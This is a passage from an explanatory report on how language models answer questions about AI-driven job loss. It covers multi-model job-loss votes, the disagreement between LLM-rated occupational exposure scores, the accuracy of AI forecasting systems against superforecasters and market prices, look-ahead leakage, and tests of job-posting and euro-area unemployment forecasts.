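Models that give a probability of human extinction when a prompt insists will probably also give a number for the unemployment rate, which has official statistics and decades of published forecasts to draw on. They might respond differently to political questions, such as whether a particular government's policies will cause AI layoffs, since most of the questions that the two GPT-6 models declined were political. Answers about unemployment will probably vary between runs too, because this variation comes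 from the way models generate text, but the amount of variation could be quite different.

The 96.7% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often users get a number. Few people ask for JSON. They ask open questions, often about their own job, in an app whose developer has added a system prompt and perhaps web search. The study tested none of these conditions, and each could make a number more or less likely.

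The 10% figure doesn't carry over to unemployment either, but the reason for the agreement might. If models agree on extinction risk because they learned from the same published estimates, they could also agree on unemployment, where Amodei's warning of 10–20% is one of the most widely repeated numbers. However, models might not look unusually uniform compared with economists, who probably disagree less about near-term unemployment than AI researchers do about extinction.

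Unemployment is the better subject in one respect, because forecasts can be checked against published figures. A researcher could ask 241 models for the US unemployment rate in a given month, with a 90% interval, and later check whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure falls inside each interval. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of its intervals should contain the published figure over enough questions. The study would also show whether more reasoning makes the intervals more accurate or just wider.

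### Six models vote on job losses

The closest thing to a multi-model forecast of job loss is a 2026 debate run by Opper, an AI company whose website lets models vote on a question, read one another's arguments and vote again. In *What percentage of American job loss before 2030*, six models had to estimate the share of US job losses before 2030 that would be directly attributable to AI, choosing a multiple of 10% from 0% to 70%. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended on 10%, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 stayed at 20%.

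These percentages are shares of jobs lost, not probabilities or unemployment rates, and the match with the 10% for extinction is a coincidence. The answers are also not independent, because Gemini moved from 30% to 10% after it received the other models' arguments, in particular Claude's argument that automating 30% of working hours differs from eliminating 30% of jobs. According to one line of the summary, all the models agreed on 10%, but two of them still voted for 20%.

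A bigger problem is that the models' reasoning applied the percentages to different totals, so Claude's lower percentage described a larger loss than Grok's. Grok estimated that AI would eliminate 10–15 million of the 60–80 million jobs lost in total, which it rounded to 20%. Claude assumed 60–70 million separations a year, including people who quit, which adds up to hundreds of millions by 2030. Claude said 10% of that would be tens of millions of jobs. It may have chosen 10% only because the next option down was zero. Grok's total is also a problem, because Grok assumed that 4% of 160 million jobs disappear each year, and at that rate it would take nearly a decade to lose 60 million.

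Models can also give different answers to a question even when they agree about the economy. In another Opper vote, on whether AI will destroy a lot of jobs and create unemployment, Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes because the other models had all conceded that some jobs would disappear. One model that voted no had conceded this, but answered that large and lasting unemployment was not the most certain outcome. The models split again when Opper asked whether AI will have a negative impact on employment, and one cited a World Economic Forum projection of 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030 in support of its answer.

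Some answers fit none of the four usual kinds. Opper asked Grok 4.3 an open question about whether AI will create enough new work, and the model replied that AI "will not create enough lasting jobs to compensate for those it displaces". This forecast has no probability, date or hedge. A coding scheme would need a separate category for flat assertions like this one, which may mislead users more than a refusal does.

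### A number that ChatGPT did not give

Sometimes the people asking a chat model supply the number themselves. In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (October 2025), the Democratic staff of the US Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions reported that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. They labeled their table of the hardest-hit occupations "ChatGPT's prediction".

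The staff asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 work tasks. For each task, the model chose whether AI could automate it fully within ten years, partially, only with a human involved, or not at all. The staff then combined the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the result into a percentage of workers displaced. Finally, they multiplied that percentage by the occupation's 2023 employment and added up the results.

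GPT-4.1 supplied something close to an exposure score, which the Senate HELP Committee minority staff converted into job losses. Their method projects that 89% of fast-food and counter workers would lose their jobs, without accounting for what the machines would cost or whether restaurants would want them. The staff write that nobody knows exactly what will happen, and describe the result as one potential future in which companies adopt AI aggressively. GPT-4.1's answer might have been quite different if they had asked it directly how many jobs would disappear.

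### Lists of threatened jobs, and asking twice

Journalists have mostly asked chatbots for lists, and the chatbots readily supply them. In September 2026, a Tom's Guide writer asked four chatbots to rank the ten jobs most likely to be replaced by AI next. *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity to rank the 10 jobs* mentions no refusals. All four lists included customer service representatives, which the article presents as the job the chatbots agreed was most at risk, but only ChatGPT ranked it first. Gemini and Perplexity ranked data entry first, and Claude ranked interpreters and translators first. A month later, in Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity to find out*, the same writer asked the same four for the ten safest jobs and again looked for roles the lists had in common.

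A model that answers with a ranking avoids making a forecast almost as well as one that refuses to answer. The ranking has no dates or probabilities, so the job in first place might have a 90% chance of disappearing by 2030 or a 5% chance. Asking for the ranking also means assuming that AI will replace ten kinds of job next, and a worried reader would most want to know whether that is true.

Illingworth (2026), in *What jobs can AI not do?*, asked three chatbots which jobs should never be handed to AI. The question is about what ought to happen, but readers will take the answers as lists of safe careers. ChatGPT named 20 jobs, including surgeon, judge and pilot, and Gemini named five areas. Claude named no professions and listed Illingworth's own duties as a university professor, such as marking and reviewing grant applications. He uses that Claude account for his work and assumes that Claude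 drew on files in which he describes his job. Those files seem to have led Claude to treat the question as one about his job. The chatbots might also give different lists if asked the same question again.

Illingworth asked ChatGPT the same question three more times and got a different list each time. Four attempts by one person can't show how unstable such lists are in general, but 46% of the variance in Kauk's data was between runs, which suggests that numerical answers are unstable too. Asking again in a new conversation, to see which parts of the answer recur, is a minimum check for anybody who plans to act on a chatbot's answer about their career.

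## Do models agree on which jobs are exposed?

Exposure scores come from a written procedure, unlike a chatbot's list of threatened jobs, which comes with no method a reader could check. Researchers can therefore give several models the same instructions and see whether the scores match.

### From a list of tasks to a score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, introduced the procedure that most later studies follow. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. The version they used had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. A rater gives each task one of three labels:

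- E0: a language model could not halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality.
- E1: a language model could do so on its own.
- E2: a language model could do so only with extra software built around it.

If all tasks count equally, the occupation's score is

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{n_{E1} + w \, n_{E2}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $w$ is the weight given to tasks that need extra software. Researchers set $w$ to 0, 0.5 or 1. Imagine an occupation with 20 tasks, about the average in O\*NET, of which 4 are E1 and 8 are E2. Its exposure is 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the weight. The choice matters just as much in the real data. Going by the human raters' labels, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% have at least half exposed once extra software counts.

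"GPTs are GPTs" estimates that about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed and about 19% have at least half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between tasks where AI helps a worker and tasks where it replaces one, and they did not predict how fast companies would adopt AI.

They used both people and GPT-4 as raters. Many later studies rely on GPT-4's labels, including the Stanford research on young workers in exposed occupations. As recently as November 2026, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* used them as its main measure of exposure to language models, while noting that the labels don't record workers actually completing tasks with AI.

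### Economists are 10%, 50% or 80% exposed

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compares ratings from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which were given the same rubric and task descriptions. Mean exposure ranged from 14% with Gemini to 51% with Claude. Pairs of models gave the same label to only 57–73% of tasks. Two raters choosing among three labels at random would agree on a third of them.

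Sources differ on what the 14% and 51% measure. The paper's abstract describes them as mean exposure, the average share of a job's tasks that are exposed. But in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin herself calls them the share of *occupations* with high exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives separate figures for "high risk" occupations, which make up 3% of the total according to one model and 51% according to another.

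The Financial Times article *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed according to GPT-4's original labels, just over 50% according to GPT-5's and 80% according to Claude's. It gives no figure for Gemini. If economists had 20 equally important tasks, GPT-4 and Claude would have to label at least 14 of them differently to produce that gap. The models also differed on accountants, whom Claude rated highly exposed and Gemini much less so.

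Real progress could explain part of the gap. GPT-5's scores were on average about twice GPT-4's, and a model trained later has seen more text about what AI can do. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 all came out in 2025, so progress can't explain much of the 3.6-fold gap between them. The models also seem to interpret the question differently. Claude gave high scores to jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini scored them very low. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found the most disagreement over supervisors and occupations that mix mental and physical work.

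Newer models' scores may also reflect how much people already use AI. Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026) gives the example of financial analysts, who use AI heavily. A model that has learned this from its training text may rate their work as more exposed, even if AI is no better at it than at other work. Oddly, GPT-4's scores, the oldest, match measured AI use best. The Financial Times suggests that the newer models' scores may turn out to match AI use in 2028.

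### The same jobs data, with opposite conclusions

Economists use exposure scores to look for AI's effect on employment. They compare how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations, a method called difference-in-differences. If the more exposed occupations did worse, AI is a possible cause.

Yin and colleagues repeated this comparison with each model's scores, keeping everything else the same. The estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment, while another's gave a rise that was not significant. That rise is better read as no detectable effect than as evidence that AI creates jobs. Even so, whether a researcher reported job losses would have depended on which model they chose.

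A chat model that searches the web for evidence about AI and jobs will find studies of this kind. Before relying on one, a user would want to know which model produced its exposure scores and whether the result holds with another model's scores.

### Models agree better on the order than on the amount

Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate with each other". Other researchers have found much closer agreement. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), since updated with 2026 models, Henseke, Davies and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupation groups. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three recent models rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each O\*NET task by reinforcement learning. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) compared fourteen models' ratings for a study of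 Chinese job advertisements.

| | Models | Agreement between models | Mean score, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 3 | Same label for 57–73% of tasks | 14% to 51% |
| Henseke and colleagues | 9 | Rank correlation of 0.74–0.92 | 29% to 46% |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | 3 | Correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 with the main model | 29.0 to 33.1 out of 100 |
| *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* | 14 | Single-model reliability of 0.81 | Not given |

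A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The agreement measures in the table are not directly comparable, but the last three studies clearly found more agreement than the first.

The rubric probably explains much of the difference. In Eloundou and colleagues' version, a model must choose one label for a whole task, so a small difference in judgement can move a task from 0 to 1. Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each label. When they had one of their models use the original single-label rubric, the agreement between its new and earlier ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a more detailed rubric that scores eight features of each task from 1 to 10.

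Easy cases also raise the agreement. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, 44% of tasks score zero because they need a human body, and models seldom disagree about whether a task such as washing dishes is physical. The effect is clearest in the comparison with the middle version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores ($w = 0.5$), where the correlation is 0.91 across all tasks but only 0.38 without the physical ones. The two indices measure different things, so they needn't match, but much of their apparent agreement comes from the difference between physical work and office work, and they agree much less about office work alone.

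Even in Henseke and colleagues' study, the models disagreed about how many British jobs are highly exposed. The share scoring above 50% ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The study therefore used only each job's rank. Users can similarly trust "accountants are more exposed than roofers" more than "accountants are 80% exposed".

### What disagreement reveals, and what averaging can't fix

Claude rated economists as 80% exposed, while GPT-4 rated them as 10% exposed. A confident answer from a single model leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of model, which in this case is most of the uncertainty.

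Asking the same model to rate a job's exposure again mainly shows how consistent that model is. Henseke and colleagues ran two models five times each, and the ratings from a single run had a reliability of 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Reliability was lower between developers (0.76) and between versions of Google's own models (0.75). The researchers had set the two repeated models to vary little from run to run, so a chat app may be less consistent.

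An obvious solution is to average several models. Henseke and colleagues describe each model's rating of a task as

$$\text{rating}_r = \text{true exposure} + b + \delta_r + u_r,$$

where $\delta_r$ is the usual bias of model $r$, $u_r$ is its random error on this task and $b$ is an error that all the models share. If the models' own errors are independent, with a combined variance of $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of an average of $N$ models is

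$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Averaging ratings from more models reduces the errors specific to each model, but not the error they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all models overstate exposure by 15 percentage points and that their individual errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10. The typical error of the average is then 18 points with one model and 15.4 with nine, and it never falls below 15. The shared error doesn't affect the spread between models, so someone estimating accuracy from that spread would conclude that the nine-model average was accurate to within about 3 points.

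Averaging the British ratings across models raised their reliability from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for nine. But high reliability only means a similar set of models would give similar ratings, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

The models may well share an error. As with extinction risk, they may be repeating a common opinion from the text they were all trained on. They also all rate the same list of tasks, which omits things like trust between colleagues and knowledge that nobody has written down. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs can't be broken down into tasks. The uncertainty is therefore at least as large as the disagreement between models. The range of 10–80% for economists shows that nobody knows their exposure well, but even a range of 45–50% would not have shown that the estimate was reliable.

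Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models, and Henseke and colleagues did so for all their main estimates. They found that pay in more exposed British occupations had fallen relative to other occupations, whichever of the nine models supplied the exposure scores, though the fall began before ChatGPT was released. The choice of model accounted for about 5% of the uncertainty in that estimate, compared with 92% in their basic estimate for online job adverts.

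Combining different methods may help more than combining models, since a measure based on patents or expert ratings may not share a language model's errors. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues combined five older and newer exposure measures. Together, these explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, considerably more than any one of them alone.

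### Using evidence instead of a model's opinion

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that researchers should stop inferring exposure only from what a model has already learned. One source of evidence is records of how people use chatbots, but chatbot users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment. When they built exposure scores from such records, the estimated effect on employment varied 1.9-fold depending on the source of the records, and had opposite signs for Claude's consumer and business users.

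Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to make the model's reasoning more concrete. A language model plays a worker in a particular job, breaks a task into steps and estimates how many minutes each takes. It then receives an example of a chatbot's work on the task and estimates how many minutes the chatbot would save at each step. The researchers remove irrelevant steps, add up the savings, repeat the process three times and take the median.

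One of their examples is a computer programmer designing and revising a program. The chatbot saves 25 of the 60 minutes spent drawing the workflow and 25 of the 45 spent writing the core of the algorithm, but only 8 of the 25 spent going through the design with colleagues. Over all eight steps listed, including any that the researchers later removed as irrelevant, it saves 115 of 290 minutes, or about 40%. That would meet Wan and colleagues' 25% threshold for a substantial saving, but not the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues required.

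Looking at individual steps can lower a score considerably. With a standard rubric, the estimated time savings for a restaurant host taking reservations were 80–100%. In the simulation, they were 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's booking system can't update the waiting list.

Wan and colleagues estimate that current chatbots could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of US occupations. An estimate based on a rubric was 68.7%. Apart from the need for a physical presence, the main obstacles to saving time were privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot can't access. AI agents that work directly in those systems might save more time, but the study did not cover them.

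The simulation shows why a task got its score, so a programmer could object that drawing the workflow never takes an hour. But a language model estimated the minutes, and nobody timed real workers. Of the tasks with substantial predicted savings, 79% showed little or no use of Claude. Workers may not have discovered these uses yet, they may use other chatbots, or the savings may be smaller than the model estimated.

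### What to conclude from "your job is highly exposed"

An exposure score of 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance of losing the job. Wan and colleagues stress that exposure doesn't guarantee either higher productivity or displacement. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say much the same about their own index, even though they designed it to capture automation rather than assistance.

If a firm's ten accountants spend half their hours on tasks that AI can do in half the time, the firm needs 25% fewer hours for the same work. Seven or eight accountants are enough if its workload stays the same, but it still needs all ten if lower fees bring in a third more clients. The exposure score is the same in both cases because it contains no information about the firm's customers, its costs or what else the accountants could do.

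The scores do contain some information. In Henseke and colleagues' survey, if you paired a random worker who used AI at work with one who didn't, the AI user would have the higher index score about 72% of the time. The activities the models rated highest included reading and writing long documents. Someone whose job is rated "highly exposed" can reasonably infer that the job involves a lot of this kind of work and that a chatbot could speed up some of it.

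It then makes sense to ask the chatbot which tasks its answer refers to, how much time AI would save on each, and whether that requires access to the employer's systems. The worker knows the job and can correct the answer. Asking another developer's chatbot the same questions shows roughly how much the result depends on the model. The answers are likely to differ most for supervisors. Yin says she wouldn't change her own job or her child's degree subject because of a single measure.

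A low exposure score doesn't guarantee that a job is safe from AI. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low under Eloundou and colleagues' method because their work involves little text. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate the same jobs as relatively easy to train AI for, because instruments show immediately whether an action worked.

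## How good are model forecasts once the outcome is known?

Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, unlike an exposure score of 80%, which no later event can show to be wrong. They have now scored forecasts on thousands of questions about politics, markets, science and sport. By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting such events about as well as the best people. Far fewer studies have tested forecasts about jobs or the economy, and they mostly check a model's best guess rather than its stated uncertainty.

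### Level with superforecasters on one benchmark

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on questions whose answers are not yet known. Half are "dataset" questions, generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting and betting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called the gap modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The gap had more or less closed by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries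 from xAI and Google DeepMind.

"Indistinguishable" here means that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a moderate difference. The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

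Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the ForecastBench comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). Its forecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, but for ForecastBench they worked largely alone and updated little. The company has a commercial interest, but the point is fair. ForecastBench shows that AI systems have caught up with the median of some individual forecasts from two years ago, which is easier to match than a team that keeps revising its answers.

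### Most entries do worse than the market price

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench's market questions include a recent price from the source site, which a model could repeat as its own forecast. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 36 cents, bettors put the chance at about 36%. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

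Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a forecaster would do by simply repeating the price. This pseudonymous analysis uses ForecastBench's own index, which first adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and then converts it:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores about 50.

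| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have done better by copying the market price than by using it as one piece of evidence. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and a little more accurate than the price in the prompt.

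The index can't be compared across dates. As late as April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). None of their forecasts changed after that, but their index had fallen to 75.6 by August because the difficulty adjustment depends on the whole pool of questions. A change of a few points is therefore weak evidence about anyone's skill.

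Market prices also seem to help with economic questions. The Financial Times compared forecasts of the US central bank's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched the market, and the superforecasters beat both. The AI system explained one of its forecasts by stating that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

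No comparable market price exists for a question about unemployment in 2040. The 51.5 in the table suggests that some models have very little ability to forecast market questions without a market price. But that figure is a median over many runs, and stronger models can do much better, as OpenAI's o3 did in a test described below.

### Professionals, bots and the Metaculus Cup

In four quarterly contests that Metaculus ran between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots every time. In February 2026 Metaculus launched FutureEval, which gives the major models a standard prompt and scores them continuously on open questions. Metaculus (2026) projected that models would overtake its community of forecasters by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

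The first date was slightly too early. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the best models were still approaching the community's level in May. FutureEval's model ranking leaves out systems that companies have built specially for forecasting, which compete in its separate bot tournaments. Alexander estimated that the best of these systems would score about 31 on the same scale, compared with 36 for the professionals.

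People and specialised AI systems compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. In spring 2026 people took the first two places, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. On 5 September, a bot won for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

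With only fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the rankings. Midway through the summer cup, Preseen's system had dropped from third place in spring to about fortieth, and only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens these tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Together, the cup and ForecastBench are good evidence that the best systems are close to the best people on this kind of question, but they don't establish which is better.

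### A chat model is only one part of these systems

The systems that do best in these contests are not chat apps, though they usually contain the same models. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, and measure what its parts contribute. It works in three steps:

1. Several copies of a model research the question separately. Each decides what to search for next in light of what it has found, then gives a probability.
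2. A supervising model looks for points on which the copies disagree, runs more searches to settle them and gives a combined probability.
3. A formula adjusts the combined probability to correct for the models' usual bias.

They compared the system with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on its own. The table gives Brier scores.

| | ForecastBench, 498 questions | Its market questions (76) | Harder market questions (1,610) |
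|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| Full system | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 | 0.074 | – |
| Market price | – | 0.097 | 0.111 |

On the ForecastBench questions, o3 alone did worse than the superforecasters, but the full system matched them. In a separate experiment on the same benchmark, letting the model search improved its score from 0.123 to 0.114, more than half of the total gain. Search helped more on market questions, improving the score from 0.116 to 0.085 without using market prices. But on the harder questions, which covered politics, economics and technology, even the full system did worse than the market.

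Repeated sampling helps because any single run may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues found that a plain average of several runs was hard to beat. Asking a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final figure gave worse results, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. It did better only when it could search for missing facts.

The last step deals with calibration. The researchers found that models lean toward 50%: when an event has a true probability of 85%, a model might say 60%. They think RLHF is the likely cause, though that remains a guess. To correct the bias they use Platt scaling, which converts a stated probability $p$ into a new one, $p'$:

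$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ come from settled questions. If $b$ is above 1, the formula pushes probabilities away from the middle. With $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, for example, 60% becomes 69% and 80% becomes 94%. When Metaculus applied the same kind of correction to two quarters of bots' forecasts, the forecasts' Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. That is about as much as Bridgewater's whole system gained over o3 on ForecastBench, although the questions were different.

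The same formula would turn a 7% chance of unemployment above 10% into 0.6%. That would be an improvement if the model hedges on this question as it does on the questions used to derive the formula. If the 7% was already reasonable, the correction would understate a real risk. Telling the Future reports that forecasting agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, so not all systems err toward caution.

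Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts ordinary chat models about six months behind the specialised systems, which is an informed estimate rather than a measurement. The estimate presumably refers to a model that reasons at length about a forecasting question. A user who types a casual question into a fast chat mode without web search gets a single answer, with no averaging or correction, from a model whose knowledge may be a year old.

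### Look-ahead leakage

Bridgewater's main tests used questions whose outcomes were already known. This avoided waiting for results, but the researchers had to keep the outcomes from the model. A model with access to information from after the forecast date can look up or recall the answer while appearing to predict it, a problem called look-ahead leakage.

Alur and colleagues give the example of the question "Will Alphabet's stock price reach $190 by December 2024?" Suppose a system has to answer as if it were July 2024. It searches for "Google stock price analysis", and the search engine returns an article reporting that the price passed $190. This can happen even when the search engine is set to exclude anything published after July, because websites update old articles and search engines often get the dates wrong. If the system then answers 99%, it will score very well even though it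 found the outcome instead of predicting it.

The researchers had another model check the search results for leaks, and they estimate that about 1.65% of results contained one. That sounds negligible, but a forecast may draw on many results. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecast based on 20 search results would have a 28% chance of including at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0165)^{20} \approx 0.28$$

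Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the real figure may be lower. A leaked article also doesn't always settle the question. But the checking model missed 9 of 25 leaks in a hand-checked sample.

A model may also have seen the outcome in its training data. A model trained on text up to the end of 2025 has probably read that US unemployment was 4.6% in November of that year, so asking it to "predict" the figure tests its memory. Live contests avoid both problems because the outcomes are unknown when the models answer, as Epoch AI notes of ForecastBench. Studies of jobs and the economy have mostly used past data, so it matters when each model's training data ended.

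### Forecasts of job postings

The closest test to the subject of AI and jobs is by Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*. They used two sources:

- The job site Indeed publishes an index of US job postings in 55 sectors, measured against the level of February 2020. Models saw the figures for 2020–2023 and had to forecast 2024 and 2025, either by year or by quarter.
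- The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* supplied annual estimates for ten groups of AI-related jobs. Models forecast either 2023–2024 or the longer period 2020–2024 from the years before.

The three models, GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, were already old, with training data that ended in late 2023. The researchers asked each model to forecast in three ways: by continuing the series directly, by giving a multiplier for each period (1.05 for growth of 5%), and by listing relevant events before forecasting. They also gave the models seven personas, such as an HR manager or a policy researcher.

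The baseline is a moving average, whose forecast is the mean of the three latest figures. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over sectors, and each row includes the best of the nine combinations of model and prompt.

| Data and period | Moving average | Best model result | Model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed, annual, 2024–2025 | 1,525 | 656 | GPT-4o-mini, multipliers |
| Indeed, quarterly, 2024–2025 | 526 | 1,206 | GPT-4o-mini, direct |
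| World Economic Forum, 2023–2024 | 2,572 | 1,650 | Llama 70B, events |
| World Economic Forum, 2020–2024 | 1,537 | 773 | Llama 70B, events |

The square roots of these errors show roughly how far off the forecasts were. On annual postings, the best model setting was typically off by about 26 index points and the moving average by 39. On quarterly postings, the best model setting was off by about 35 points and the moving average by 23.

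Five of the nine combinations beat the moving average on annual data, but none did on quarterly data. The annual win is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because an average of three annual figures goes back to 2021 and reacts very slowly when hiring changes direction. An average of three quarters covers only the previous nine months. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also overstates how accurate the models would be for a user, who has to choose a setting in advance.

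That choice would have been risky, because GPT-4o-mini with multipliers had the lowest error on annual postings, but the same model and prompt produced an average error of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ on quarterly postings. Each multiplier applies to the previous forecast, so mistakes compound. For example, a model that wrote 105 instead of 1.05 each quarter would inflate its forecast another hundredfold each time.

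The results for 2020–2024 are the least trustworthy, because most of that period falls before the models' training data ended. Osborn and colleagues say the models probably did better on 2020–2024 than on 2023–2024 because they had seen some of the outcomes in training. Part of the improvement must have another cause, because the moving average, which has no training data, also did better on the longer period. The lowest model error was 64% of the moving average's error for 2023–2024 and 50% for 2020–2024.

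The models gave single figures without probabilities or intervals, so the study can't measure their calibration. Job postings are also an imperfect guide to employment, since companies can post fewer vacancies without cutting staff. Newer models might do much better on the same data, but a fair test would need outcomes from after their training.

### Euro-area unemployment

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) tested forecasts of unemployment itself. Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks a panel of professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o for 50 rounds between 2013 and 2025. Each prompt included the bank's latest press release and current economic figures. They repeated every round with 2,368 short biographies of imaginary experts, one per prompt, and took the median answer.

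| Unemployment forecast for | GPT-4o, average error | Human panel, average error |
|---|---|---|
| *Surveys from 2013–2023* | | |
| Current year | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Next year | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Two years ahead | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Long term (about five years) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Surveys from 2024–2025* | | |
| Current year | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Next year | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The errors are in percentage points. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it may have learned many of the outcomes in the upper part of the table. Even so, its error for the current year was twice the human panel's.

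The lower part is a fairer test, but it covers at most six survey rounds. GPT-4o did better by 0.10 percentage points for the current year and worse by 0.03 points for the next. These differences hardly matter when statistical offices publish unemployment rates to one decimal place. Errors this small also suggest that unemployment barely moved, so a forecaster could have done well by repeating the latest figure.

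The paper marks all its comparisons of which forecaster won more often as significant at the 1% level, but six rounds are too few to support that. If two forecasters are equally good and there are no ties, one of them will win all six rounds by luck about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The paper presumably counted thousands of nearly identical persona forecasts as separate evidence.

GPT-4o's answers were nearly identical whichever expert it was playing. For long-term unemployment, the standard deviation was 0.58 percentage points across the human panel and 0.02 across GPT-4o's personas. Human forecasters disagreed more about distant years than about the current one, while GPT-4o's answers varied less for distant years. Its long-term forecasts were still wrong by one percentage point on average. The survey also collects probability distributions, but the researchers tested only single-figure forecasts.

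Dropping the biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy. Osborn and colleagues did find a difference between personas, with an average error on annual job postings of about 950 for the HR manager and about 1,640 for the AI specialist, but their personas came with advice on how to forecast. The HR manager's prompt included an instruction to "cap implausible year-over-year spikes". Advice to avoid extreme answers can change a model's forecast a good deal, even if telling it that it is an economist with an interest in business cycles apparently doesn't.

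### Intervals that were about as wide as they should be

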